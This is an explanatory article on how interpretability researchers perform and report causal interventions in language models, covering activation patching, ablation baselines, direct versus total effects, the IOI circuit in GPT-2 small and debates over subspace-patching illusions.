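# Reporting causal interventions in interpretability: the intervention, the baseline and the metric

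## Intervening on a network's internals

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Much of the work in the field relies on causal interventions, in which a researcher runs the network on an input, sets an internal activation (a number or vector that the network computes on the way to its output) to a chosen value, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures what happens to the output. Researchers can also study activations without changing them, for instance by training a small classifier, or probe, to predict some property of the input from them. But a successful probe only shows that the information is present. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that the network may hold the information by coincidence and never use it, which they gave as a reason to intervene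 instead.

### The residual stream and the logits

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. Each token position has a running sum, called the residual stream, that starts as the token's embedding. The model updates these sums through a series of layers, each containing several attention heads and one MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head computes weights over the tokens up to the current one and brings in information from those with large weights; researchers say that it "attends" to them. An MLP transforms the information at a single position. Each head and MLP takes the current sum as input, computes a vector and adds it to the sum.

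Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) worked this picture out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, using small models without MLP layers. They showed that each head in a layer can be treated as adding its own output to the stream, which is mathematically equivalent to the original description of the transformer, where the heads are stacked into a single block. GPT-2 small, an early language model still widely used in this work, has twelve layers of twelve heads, so at each position the heads add 144 outputs to the stream and the MLP layers add twelve. A component is any part whose output a researcher can change separately, such as a head, an MLP layer or a single neuron inside an MLP layer.

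At the last token position, where the network predicts the next token, the finished sum is

z = e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

where e is the embedding and the c's are the outputs of the components. A normalisation step divides z by its own size σ (the root mean square of its entries) and multiplies each entry by a learned factor. An unembedding matrix then takes the dot product of the result with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. If u(t) stands for the vector of token t, with the learned factors folded in, then

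logit(t) = z · u(t) / σ

The logit is the network's raw score for t as the next token. A final function, the softmax, converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) gives this form for a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. GPT-2's normalisation also subtracts the mean of the entries and adds a learned constant, which lengthens the algebra but doesn't change the point.

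A logit, like z, is a sum with one term per component if σ is treated as a constant. σ actually depends on all the components at once, but Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accept this treatment as a good approximation for any fixed input.

### A network as a causal model

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes it from others. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) define an intervention as replacing the chosen variable's function with a constant and leaving all the other functions unchanged. A trained network is a causal model whose variables are the activations and whose functions are the operations that the weights specify.

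The usual notation is do(A = a), which means setting A to the value a regardless of its inputs and recomputing everything after it. If M(x) is a score computed from the network's output on a prompt x, then M(x | do(A = a)) is the same score with A set to a. Selecting prompts on which A happens to equal a is not equivalent, because those prompts will differ from the rest in many other ways.

Researchers can run a network on the same prompt with and without any intervention, as Vig and colleagues point out, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Geiger and colleagues add that researchers can measure and manipulate networks with perfect precision, unlike weather, brains or economies. But McGrath and colleagues note that a network's variables are enormously numerous and, apart from the input and the output, have no obvious meaning. So although the size of an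 effect on a given prompt is hardly ever in doubt, it is often unclear what the effect tells us about the network, especially since researchers can set a variable to a value that the network would never compute by itself.

### The three runs of activation patching

Ablation, the bluntest intervention, is meant to remove what a component contributes, for example by setting its output to zero. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that when a network processes "The Colosseum is in", its activations carry several pieces of information at once: that the sentence is English, that it states a fact about a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. An ablation that disrupts any of these may damage the answer. Activation patching is more selective because it replaces an activation with the one the same network computed on another input, so only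 the difference between the two inputs affects the result.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, lay the procedure out in three runs:

1. Clean run: run the network on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store its activations. The correct answer is "Paris".
2. Corrupted run: run it on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output. Here the correct answer is "Rome".
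3. Patched run: run it on "The Colosseum is in" once more, but overwrite the activation of one component with the value stored in the clean run. Everything after that component computes as usual from the altered stream.

If "Paris" scores higher relative to "Rome" in the third run than in the second, the patched activation carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. The researcher then repeats the third run for every component of interest to map where patching affects the output.

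Suppose the metric is the logit difference, the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", and it is 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 0 in the patched run. Zhang and Nanda subtract the corrupted score from the patched score and divide by the difference between the clean and corrupted scores. In this example, that gives 4/8, so the patch has recovered half of the gap. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run is called denoising. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run, and the two methods don't always give the same answer.

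The choice of prompts limits what a positive result can show. Heimersheim and Nanda compare "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between these prompts finds the components that deal with the person, but not a component that makes the answer a country, since that component does the same thing on both prompts. Likewise, patching between prompts about the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum will not find a component that favours city names in general. To find where the network represents the language of the prompt, one would patch from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro".

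Negative results require even more caution. If patching an activation leaves the output unchanged, the activation may still matter, but only together with a second one, which the patch left in its corrupted state. *PatchLens* (2026), an account of these methods for non-experts, uses the same two reference points and infers too quickly from an unchanged output that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere.

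### Total and direct effect

Barez and colleagues define the effect of an intervention on a single prompt as the metric without the intervention minus the metric with it:

M(x) − M(x | do(A = a))

The intervention effect is the average drop in the metric over a stated set of prompts, so a positive value means that the original activation was helping. The set of prompts is part of the definition because the same component may have a quite different effect on another set. For example, a component that helps on half of the prompts and hurts equally on the other half has an average effect of zero.

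A report also needs to state its sign convention, because usage differs. McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, as do Zhang and Nanda. In the invented example above, the run without the intervention is the corrupted run, so the intervention effect is −4, whereas Zhang and Nanda would write 4.

An intervention on one component alters the residual stream that later components read, so their outputs may change too. An ordinary ablation or patch measures the total effect, which includes these later changes. To measure the direct effect, which excludes them, one changes the component, holds every other component at its value from the unmodified run, and looks at what reaches the output through the residual stream alone.

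For a logit, the direct effect has a simple formula. Let c be the component's original output at the last position and c̃ its replacement. Without the intervention the logit of t is z · u(t) / σ. With it, z becomes z − c + c̃, while all other terms, and σ, stay as they were. Subtracting the second logit from the first cancels everything except the changed term:

direct effect on logit(t) = (c − c̃) · u(t) / σ

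For a logit difference between a correct token t and a wrong token t′, u(t) − u(t′) replaces u(t). If the intervention sets the component's output to zero, the direct effect is the component's term in the sum, which a researcher can compute from a single run without intervening. A component that writes only at an earlier position has no direct effect because its output is not in the final sum. It can affect the logits only through an attention head.

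The formula is exact if σ is frozen, but it only approximates the effect of actually removing a vector from the stream, because the removal also changes the stream's size. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) scores heads by a dot product of this kind but does not assume that the scores add up to the true effect of an intervention, because the final normalisation and the interactions between components can both be nonlinear.

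Suppose a head's direct effect on the logit difference is 2. If a later MLP layer reads the head's output and adds 1 more to the logit difference because of it, ablating the head removes both contributions, and the total effect is 3. If the MLP layer instead adds 1 more when the head is ablated, the total effect is only 1. This compensation is usually called self-repair, and it is common enough that neither the direct effect nor the total effect can be used as a substitute for the other.

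### The IOI task in GPT-2 small

Much of what researchers know about interventions comes from one small task. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the network should continue with "Mary", the indirect object, rather than "John", the subject. The researchers generated such sentences from fifteen templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of these sentences, the indirect object's logit was higher than the subject's 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which amounts to odds of about 35 to 1 between the two names. The average probability of the correct name was only 49%, since the network also assigned probability to other words.

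Wang and colleagues then looked for the circuit behind this behaviour, that is, a set of components and connections that carries it out. They arrived at 26 attention heads in seven classes. Together these heads identify the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Four of the classes matter most for the study of interventions (head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero):

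- Name mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend from the last position to the indirect object and copy that name to the output.
- S-inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) reduce the name movers' attention to the subject, which leaves the indirect object as the name to copy.
- Negative name mover heads (10.7 and 11.10) attend to names too, but push the logit of the name down.
- Backup name mover heads, eight in all, do not normally move the name to the output but take on this role when researchers ablate the name movers.

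The other three classes detect that the subject has occurred before and pass this on to the S-inhibition heads.

The name movers and the S-inhibition heads illustrate the difference between direct and indirect influence. Name movers write the answer into the residual stream themselves, while S-inhibition heads change the answer by changing where the name movers attend, so a list of direct effects would miss much of what S-inhibition heads do. Papers also define "direct" differently, so readers need to check each paper's definition. Wang and colleagues count a route from a head through later MLP layers to the output as direct, as long as it avoids other heads, whereas McGrath and colleagues also hold the MLP layers fixed.

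The circuit is a good reference case but an incomplete explanation. With the heads outside it ablated, it reached 87% of the full network's logit difference. But the researchers also found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full network very differently, producing a gap of up to 3.09 between their scores, nearly as large as the original score. They did not intervene on the MLP layers in their main experiments, though in a preliminary test, ablating all the MLP layers after the first made the network unable to do the task.

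### Where the methods came from

Vig and colleagues first treated parts of a language model as intermediate causes, an idea they took from causal mediation analysis. In the standard example from that field, a drug gives patients headaches, so they take aspirin, which also affects their health. The drug then affects their health both directly and through the aspirin. In the language model, a neuron or an attention head takes the place of the aspirin. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. After "The man said that", the ratio was 13.1. The researchers kept "nurse" in the prompt, set a neuron to the value it had on "man", and measured how much the ratio changed. In a related experiment on attention heads in GPT-2 small, changing only ten heads matched the effect of changing all 144.

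In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied the approach to factual recall and called their version causal tracing. They ran GPT-2 XL on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added random noise to the subject's embeddings, and then restored single internal states to their values from the run without noise. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the layer 15 state at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 of those points.

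Meng and colleagues' terms can mislead readers of the later papers. They call the 18.6 points the "total effect", meaning the effect of changing the input, and the 8.7 points an "indirect effect". McGrath and colleagues start from the component instead, so in their terms the 8.7 points are a total effect. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) adds that such an indirect effect does not depend on the patched component alone, because the restored activation joins a stream whose other contributions still come from the unpatched input, and later nonlinear steps mix the two.

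Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit shifted the aim from finding influential parts of a network to explaining how those parts work together. To trace the connections between components, they introduced path patching, which changes what one component passes to chosen later ones.

These three studies share a method, but their numbers cannot be compared. Vig and colleagues changed neurons and attention weights, took the new values from an edited prompt and scored the ratio of two probabilities. Meng and colleagues restored clean states in a run with noise and scored the probability of one answer. Wang and colleagues changed the outputs of attention heads, drew the replacements from sentences with three unrelated names and scored a logit difference. An effect of 0.5 would mean something different in each case. Before anyone can interpret such a figure,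 the researchers have to report what they changed, what they put in its place and how they scored the output.

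## Stating the intervention

"Ablating head 9.9 lowered the logit difference by 1" does not give a reader enough to repeat the experiment. The researchers could have replaced the head's output at every token position or only at the last one, and they could have let every later component respond to the change or only one of them. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that together specify an ablation:

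1. Granularity: the units into which the researchers divide the network. Most circuit studies use attention heads and MLP layers, but others use whole layers, single neurons or directions inside an activation.
2. Component type: whether they change a node (everything a unit outputs), an edge (what one unit passes to one later unit) or a path (a whole chain of units from input to output).
3. Value: what they put in place of the original activation, such as zero, a mean or the activation from another prompt.
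4. Token positions: whether they intervene at all positions or only at some.
5. Direction: whether they start from the clean run and destroy information, or start from the corrupted run and restore it.
6. Set: whether they intervene on the circuit or on its complement, meaning everything outside it.

Only the choice of set presupposes a circuit. The other five arise even when researchers ablate a single head.

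### Nodes, edges and paths

Researchers can ablate an edge because every component's input is a sum with one term for each earlier component. In the IOI circuit, for example, ablating S-inhibition head 8.6 as a node changes its term in the input of every later component. Ablating the edge from 8.6 to name mover head 9.9 changes that term only in the input to 9.9, while other later heads, such as 10.0, still receive the original term. The output of 9.9 then changes, which can change the outputs of the components after it. Ablating the path from 8.6 through 9.9 directly to the logits prevents those later components from changing.

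The choice between patching a node and patching a path matters when one component may act through another. Suppose that ablating A or B lowers the logit difference, and that A comes earlier in the network. A may act only through B, or it may act on the output directly while B reads A's signal and amplifies or dampens it. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that node patching gives the same result in both cases. Patching the direct path from A to the output distinguishes them, because it has an effect only if A acts on the output directly.

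Paths are the most specific choice, but there are too many to test. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of twelve heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP layer or skip it. That makes 26 options per layer and about 10¹⁷ paths across twelve layers, without counting token positions. Miller and colleagues left paths out of their experiments for this reason.

### The circuit or its complement

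Direction and set combine into four different tests of a circuit:

| Prompt | What the researchers overwrite | Expected result if the circuit is right |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | The circuit, with corrupted activations | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | The circuit, with clean activations | The behaviour returns |
| Clean | The complement, with corrupted activations | The behaviour persists |
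| Corrupted | The complement, with clean activations | The behaviour stays absent |

Restoring the circuit in a corrupted run and ablating its complement in a clean run both test whether the circuit can produce the behaviour, but the second is stricter. Miller and colleagues note that restored components also pass clean information to later components outside the circuit, which may then help produce the behaviour. If researchers instead ablate every edge outside the circuit, information from the clean prompt can reach the output only through the circuit.

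### Seven studies, seven methods

Miller and colleagues classified seven well-known studies by these six choices. Three are the studies by Vig, Meng, Wang and their colleagues described above. In the other four, Conmy and colleagues (2023) automated the search for circuits, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied a circuit for completing Python documentation strings, Hanna and colleagues (2023) studied a circuit for greater-than comparisons, and Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied how a model recalls which sport an athlete plays.

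| Study | Granularity | Component type | Value | Positions | Direction | Set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vig and colleagues | Heads, neurons | Node | Clean run | All | Restore | Circuit |
| Meng and colleagues | Layers | Node | Clean run | Specific | Restore | Circuit |
| Wang and colleagues | Heads | Node to test, path to discover | Mean | Specific | Ablate | Complement |
| Conmy and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Edge | Corrupted run | All | Ablate | Complement |
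| Heimersheim and Janiak | Heads | Node | Clean run | All to test, specific to discover | Restore | Circuit |
| Hanna and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted run | All | Ablate | Complement |
| Nanda and colleagues | Heads, MLPs | Path | Corrupted run | Specific | Ablate | Complement |

No two rows are the same, but the closest pairs differ in only one entry. Hanna and colleagues differ from Conmy and colleagues in ablating paths rather than edges, and from Nanda and colleagues in intervening at all positions rather than specific ones. The IOI circuit shows that a difference in one entry can change the result considerably.

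### The IOI circuit under other methods

To measure the 87% of the logit difference that their circuit recovers, Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on clean prompts and replaced every node outside the circuit with its mean over prompts containing three unrelated names. They also ablated the circuit's own heads at positions where the circuit gives them no role. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and changed the method, one choice at a time:

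- Nodes to edges: the scores rose substantially.
- Mean to resample ablation, which takes the replacement from a single corrupted prompt: the scores fell. The drop was statistically significant for nodes but not for edges.
- Specified positions to all positions: the scores fell consistently.

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning the logit difference between the right and wrong names was larger in the ablated network than in the full one. Others gave scores below 0%, meaning the wrong name had the higher logit. Ablating edges at specified positions tests the hypothesis of Wang and colleagues most directly, because they had described their circuit as a set of such edges, but it gave a median well over 100%. The edges they left out must, on balance, have been lowering the logit difference.

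Miller and colleagues advise testing a circuit as its discoverers described it, using edge ablations if it was defined by edges and specific positions if it was defined at specific positions. They see no single correct answer for the remaining choices, because the method partly determines what the circuit has to do. In a tiny transformer whose program they knew exactly, one edge belonged to the circuit under zero ablation but not under resample ablation.

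They found similar sensitivity in two other circuits. When they ablated edges, the docstring circuit, in a four-layer model without MLP layers, did much better under mean ablation than under resample ablation. It also scored poorly when they restricted it to the token positions its discoverers had specified, which suggests that it performs important computation at other positions. In Pythia-2.8B, the circuit for recalling athletes' sports never gave the right answer under resample ablation, because the corrupted prompt always named an athlete from a different sport, which supplied evidence for a wrong answer. Nanda and colleagues wanted to locate where the model recalls facts rather than find a complete circuit, so this result does not refute their work.

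Later work on newer models confirms the problem, though not for every circuit. In *Circuit Condensation* (2026), the circuits do their task when the rest of the network receives activations from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, docstring circuits in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B score 0.00, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still scores 0.92. The circuits that still work when the method changes generally keep most of the network, so the choice of method seems to matter more as researchers ablate more of it.

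*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) describes a model that had learned from examples in its prompt to make every sum one too high. Ablating only selected heads made the model return to ordinary addition every time, whether their activations were replaced with zero, a mean or an activation specific to each prompt.

Researchers can also report the effect of the same heads under several interventions. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* does this with removal and with patching in two directions, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats its main zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation.

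### Noising and denoising in two small circuits

Noising and denoising can find different components even when everything else stays the same. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two hypothetical circuits. In both, components A and B feed into C, and the output equals C. Each component has the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. In the AND circuit, C is 1 only if both A and B are 1, while in the OR circuit, C is 1 if at least one of them is.

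Noising then sets components to 0 in a run whose output is 1, and denoising sets them to 1 in a run whose output is 0. The outputs after each patch are:

| Patched | AND, noising | AND, denoising | OR, noising | OR, denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A and B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the AND circuit, noising any one component breaks the behaviour, so a noising sweep over single components finds all three. Denoising A alone has no effect because B still has its corrupted value, and vice versa, so a denoising sweep finds only C. The OR circuit reverses this. Noising A alone has no effect because B still keeps C at 1, whereas denoising either A or B restores the output.

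Noising therefore tests whether an activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. A is necessary but not sufficient in the AND circuit, and sufficient but not necessary in the OR circuit. Some papers instead use these words for tests that differ in which components are ablated. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) calls a circuit sufficient if it can do the task with everything outside it ablated, and necessary if the network fails when the circuit itself is ablated.

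A component that is sufficient in a denoising experiment may still depend on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer recognises the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Denoising the neuron alone restores the answer because the neuron's clean activation already reflects the head's clean output, so the result doesn't show that the head plays no part. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words all matter.

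Both AND and OR structures are plausible in real transformers. A head that depends on an earlier head forms an AND with it, and redundant heads, such as the name movers and their backups in the IOI circuit, form something like an OR. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a third structure, the ADDER, in which the inputs contribute separate amounts. Noising fully recovers only ANDs and ADDERs, while denoising fully recovers only ORs and ADDERs. Most automated methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss parts of OR structures. A circuit with these parts missing can still score high on faithfulness, because it needs only one input of each OR to reproduce the behaviour.

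### Patching several layers together

The table also shows that the effect of a joint patch can differ from the sum of the separate effects. In the AND circuit, denoising A alone or B alone has an effect of 0, but denoising both at once restores the output completely.

The same issue arises in Meng and colleagues' study of where language models store facts. They restored the outputs of several adjacent MLP layers at once, moved this window through the network and plotted the effect at each location. The peak in the middle layers is the effect of restoring the whole window, but readers can easily mistake it for the effect of restoring only the layer at its centre.

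In GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda compared patching a window of layers together with patching each layer separately and adding up the effects. With the original study's noise and probability metric, joint patching gave peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sums for windows of three, five and ten layers. The single-layer results had only a weak peak, at layer 15. Across other combinations of metric and corruption, the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher than the summed one.

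Zhang and Nanda suggest two explanations for why patching a window of layers together can have a larger effect than the sum of patching each layer alone. Patching the whole window may keep corrupted information from re-entering between the patched layers, or the layers may jointly perform a step that none of them can perform alone. In either case, the effect should be attributed to the window as a whole. They recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the individual effects are small. A report that uses windows should state their width and whether each result comes from patching the layers together or from summing single-layer effects.

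### Patching a direction inside an activation

An intervention can also change less than a whole component. The property that interests a researcher may correspond to a direction, meaning a fixed weighted combination of the numbers in an activation, instead of any single one. Let v be a direction of length one, a the activation in the current run and a′ the activation from the other prompt. Patching along v gives

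a + (a′ · v − a · v) v

This replaces the amount of the activation that lies along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can succeed even if the network does not use the direction. Its simplest example is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden units (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second unit plus the third. The output is therefore x, and it comes entirely from the third unit. The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, while the second could change the output but is dormant because it is always 0.

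On the input 1 the hidden units are (1, 0, 1), and on the input 5 they are (5, 0, 5). Copying either the first or the second unit from the second run into the first leaves the output at 1. Patching along the direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines these two units, changes it. The activations have components 1/√2 and 5/√2 along v, so the patch adds 4/√2 times v, which is (2, 2, 0). The hidden units become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output of the second run, but the patch produced it by using variation in the disconnected unit to switch on the dormant one, and no ordinary input produces the activation (3, 2, 1).

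Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, and they looked for it in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output as intended. They patched between prompts that differed only in which name came first, aiming to make the network prefer the subject to the indirect object. They measured the percentage by which the logit difference fell, so 100% means the network's preference for the indirect object vanished, and more than 100% means it reversed.

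One direction came from the neurons of MLP layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had not found to contribute significantly. These 3,072 neurons write to a residual stream of only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activation space cannot affect the output. The other direction came from the residual stream just after that layer. No part of the stream is completely disconnected from the output, so the researchers removed the part of this direction that does not affect the name movers' queries.

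| What the researchers patched | MLP layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction keeps most of its effect when the disconnected part is removed, as expected if the network used it. The MLP direction loses most of its effect, and copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthens the original answer. Overfitting does not explain the result, because the test sentences had different names, objects, places and templates from the training ones. The researchers also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that changed recalled facts but had the same defect.

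Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had worked on DAS themselves, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They regard these cases as discoveries about how networks spread information over many units. They argue that inputs naturally cause variation in directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction will often have a disconnected part.

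Wu and colleagues' main example is the third unit of the toy network, which Makelov and colleagues accept genuinely carries the signal. Its direction (0, 0, 1) splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched from the input 5 into the input 1 along the remainder alone, the output rose only to 1.8, which is 20% of the full change, so by this standard the genuine direction would also be an illusion.

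But the 20% depends on the length of the remainder. Makelov and colleagues patch along the entire line that the remainder spans, which is equivalent to rescaling the remainder to length one. The hidden units then become (1, 1.6, 1.8), the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes. Wu and colleagues incorrectly predict in a footnote that rescaling would increase the loss. However, the suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the rescaled test, because in a network with a single output the connected parts of all directions lie on the same line. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the test works. The evidence from GPT-2, where the connected part has up to 768 dimensions, is more informative.

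Wu and colleagues also question the size of the MLP direction's effect. It changed the preferred name in only 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. A fall of about 50% in the logit difference can be trivial. For example, if the probability of the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues address this kind of objection in their paper. They argue that circuits often contain several components with the same role, and that three components with effects of this size would change the answer. Wu and colleagues have a stronger case on factual recall, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, and such a direction would probably not work for others.

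The two groups largely agree on the measurements. Wu and colleagues ran DAS on the same task and changed the answer as intended in about 70% of cases when patching the residual stream and 4% when patching the MLP layer. The groups disagree about what a successful patch means. It proves that changing the activation along this direction can change the output, but not that the network uses the direction on ordinary prompts. The effect of patching the whole activation is evidence about whether it does.

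Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, made this comparison in fourteen models with up to 32 billion parameters. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of the whole. A learned direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole activation only if the rest of the activation pushes the output the other way. They tested this first on the final state of the residual stream, where copying the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire prompt. Directions trained with the usual loss, which keeps rewarding a larger effect, had median effects between 1.64 and 3.00 times this full effect, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, so that it rewarded matching the full effect, the median deviation was 3%, which shows that most of the excess came from the training objective.

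In six smaller models, patching along a direction trained with the usual loss had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. At 4,300 sites, patching along the direction changed the output even though patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or in combination with another part of the sentence. Makelov and colleagues described this pattern, although most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the prompt. A report on a learned direction should therefore give the loss used to train it and the effect of patching the whole activation at the same site.

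### Completeness and selectivity

Even a fully specified intervention may not do what the researchers intended. Suppose they want to change whether a network represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. The edit might leave part of the old value in place or also disturb the representation of another noun. Either would make the effect on the output hard to interpret.

Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, proposed a way to measure both failures. After the intervention, they apply separate probes, trained on different data from those that guided the edit. Completeness measures how close the probe's verdict on the target property comes to the intended one. If the aim was "plural" and the probe gives plural a probability of 0.9, completeness is 0.9. If the aim was to remove the property altogether, the ideal verdict is 50% for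 each value, and a probability of 0.9 gives a completeness of only 0.2. (In circuit research, "completeness" usually refers instead to whether a circuit includes everything that contributes to the behaviour.)

Selectivity measures how little the intervention changes the probe's prediction for another property. It equals one minus the ratio of the change in the probe's probabilities to the largest possible change. If the probability that another noun is plural falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the change is 0.3 out of a possible 0.9, and selectivity is about 0.67. The researchers combine completeness and selectivity in a harmonic mean, which they call reliability. An intervention that does nothing has perfect selectivity but zero completeness, so its reliability is zero.

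They tested six methods in BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target was the number of the subject, "boy", and the property to preserve was the number of "keys". These are the scores in the final layer, with each method at its most reliable setting:

| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
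| AlterRep | Switch the value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Switch the value | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| AutoAttack | Switch the value | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | Switch the value | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | Remove the property | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Remove the property | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep and INLP are useful to compare because they use the same trained classifiers. AlterRep moves the activation to the opposite value, while INLP tries to erase the value, and their completeness differs by a factor of three. Canby and colleagues suggest that the idea of erasure is part of the problem. A sentence can have "boys" instead of "boy", but English has no version of the noun without a number, so the probes were never trained on an activation that represents one. Some of INLP's low score may therefore reflect how the probes behave on unfamiliar activations.

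The ranking also depends on the layer. FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack, which can make nonlinear changes, were the most reliable methods in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. No method was reliable in every layer, so a method's score in one layer can't be assumed to hold in another.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (2026) applies the same measures to a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and to the much smaller Pythia-70M. It also introduces a method, HDMI, that reaches perfect completeness and is more reliable than AlterRep, FGSM and PGD on nearly all the tasks tested. But even a perfect score reflects only what a probe can detect, and later layers of the network may use the activation differently.

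## Stating the baseline: what replaces the activation

Interpretability papers use "baseline" for two things. In the intervention effect M(x) − M(x | do(A = a)), it can refer to a, the value that replaces the original activation, or to M(x), the score that researchers compare the intervened run with. "Relative to a zero baseline" could mean that they set a head's output to zero or measured the distance from a score of zero. It is clearer to call a the "replacement value" and M(x), or any score used in its place, the "reference score". The replacement value determines which information the intervention removes and sometimes which information it adds.

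### The common replacement values

Let A(x) be a component's activation on the prompt x, and let D be the reference distribution, the prompts from which researchers compute or draw the replacement activation.

| Method | Replacement for A(x) | What it removes | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | 0 | The whole output, including whatever is the same on every prompt | Token positions, including whether the first one counts |
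| Mean ablation | Average of A(x′) over D | What varies across D | D, its size, and whether each position has its own average |
| Resample ablation | A(x′), with x′ drawn at random from D | What varies across D, but it brings in the information of x′ | D, the number of draws, and how prompts of unequal length line up |
| Counterfactual ablation | A(π(x)), where π(x) is a prompt paired with x | What differs between x and π(x) | The rule π that forms the pairs |
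| Gaussian noise | A(x) + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, s²) | An uncertain share, depending on s | s, the place where the noise enters, and the number of draws |
| Optimal ablation | The constant that minimises the expected loss over D | What varies across D | D, the loss, and how the researchers fitted the constant |

The names of these baselines are not standard. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish resample from counterfactual ablation, as the table does, whereas Miller and colleagues use "resample ablation" for both. "Gaussian" is also ambiguous. Meng and colleagues added noise to the token embeddings and let the network compute everything else from them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) instead replaces a head's entire activation A(x) with a sample from a Gaussian that has the mean and standard deviation of the head's real activations.

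The difference between zero and mean ablation is easiest to see if one splits the activation in two, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) does for attention heads:

A(x) = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the average activation over the reference distribution and δ(x) is the deviation from it on this prompt. Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). Suppose a head directly adds 5 to the logit difference on one prompt and 4 on average over the reference prompts. Counting only this direct effect, zero ablation lowers the logit difference by 5, which includes the head's average contribution of 4, while mean ablation lowers it by only 1.

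Resample ablation would also lower the score by 1 on average, though a single draw could give a quite different result. If the score is linear in the activation, mean ablation and the average of many resample ablations agree up to sampling error. A larger difference means that later parts of the network respond nonlinearly.

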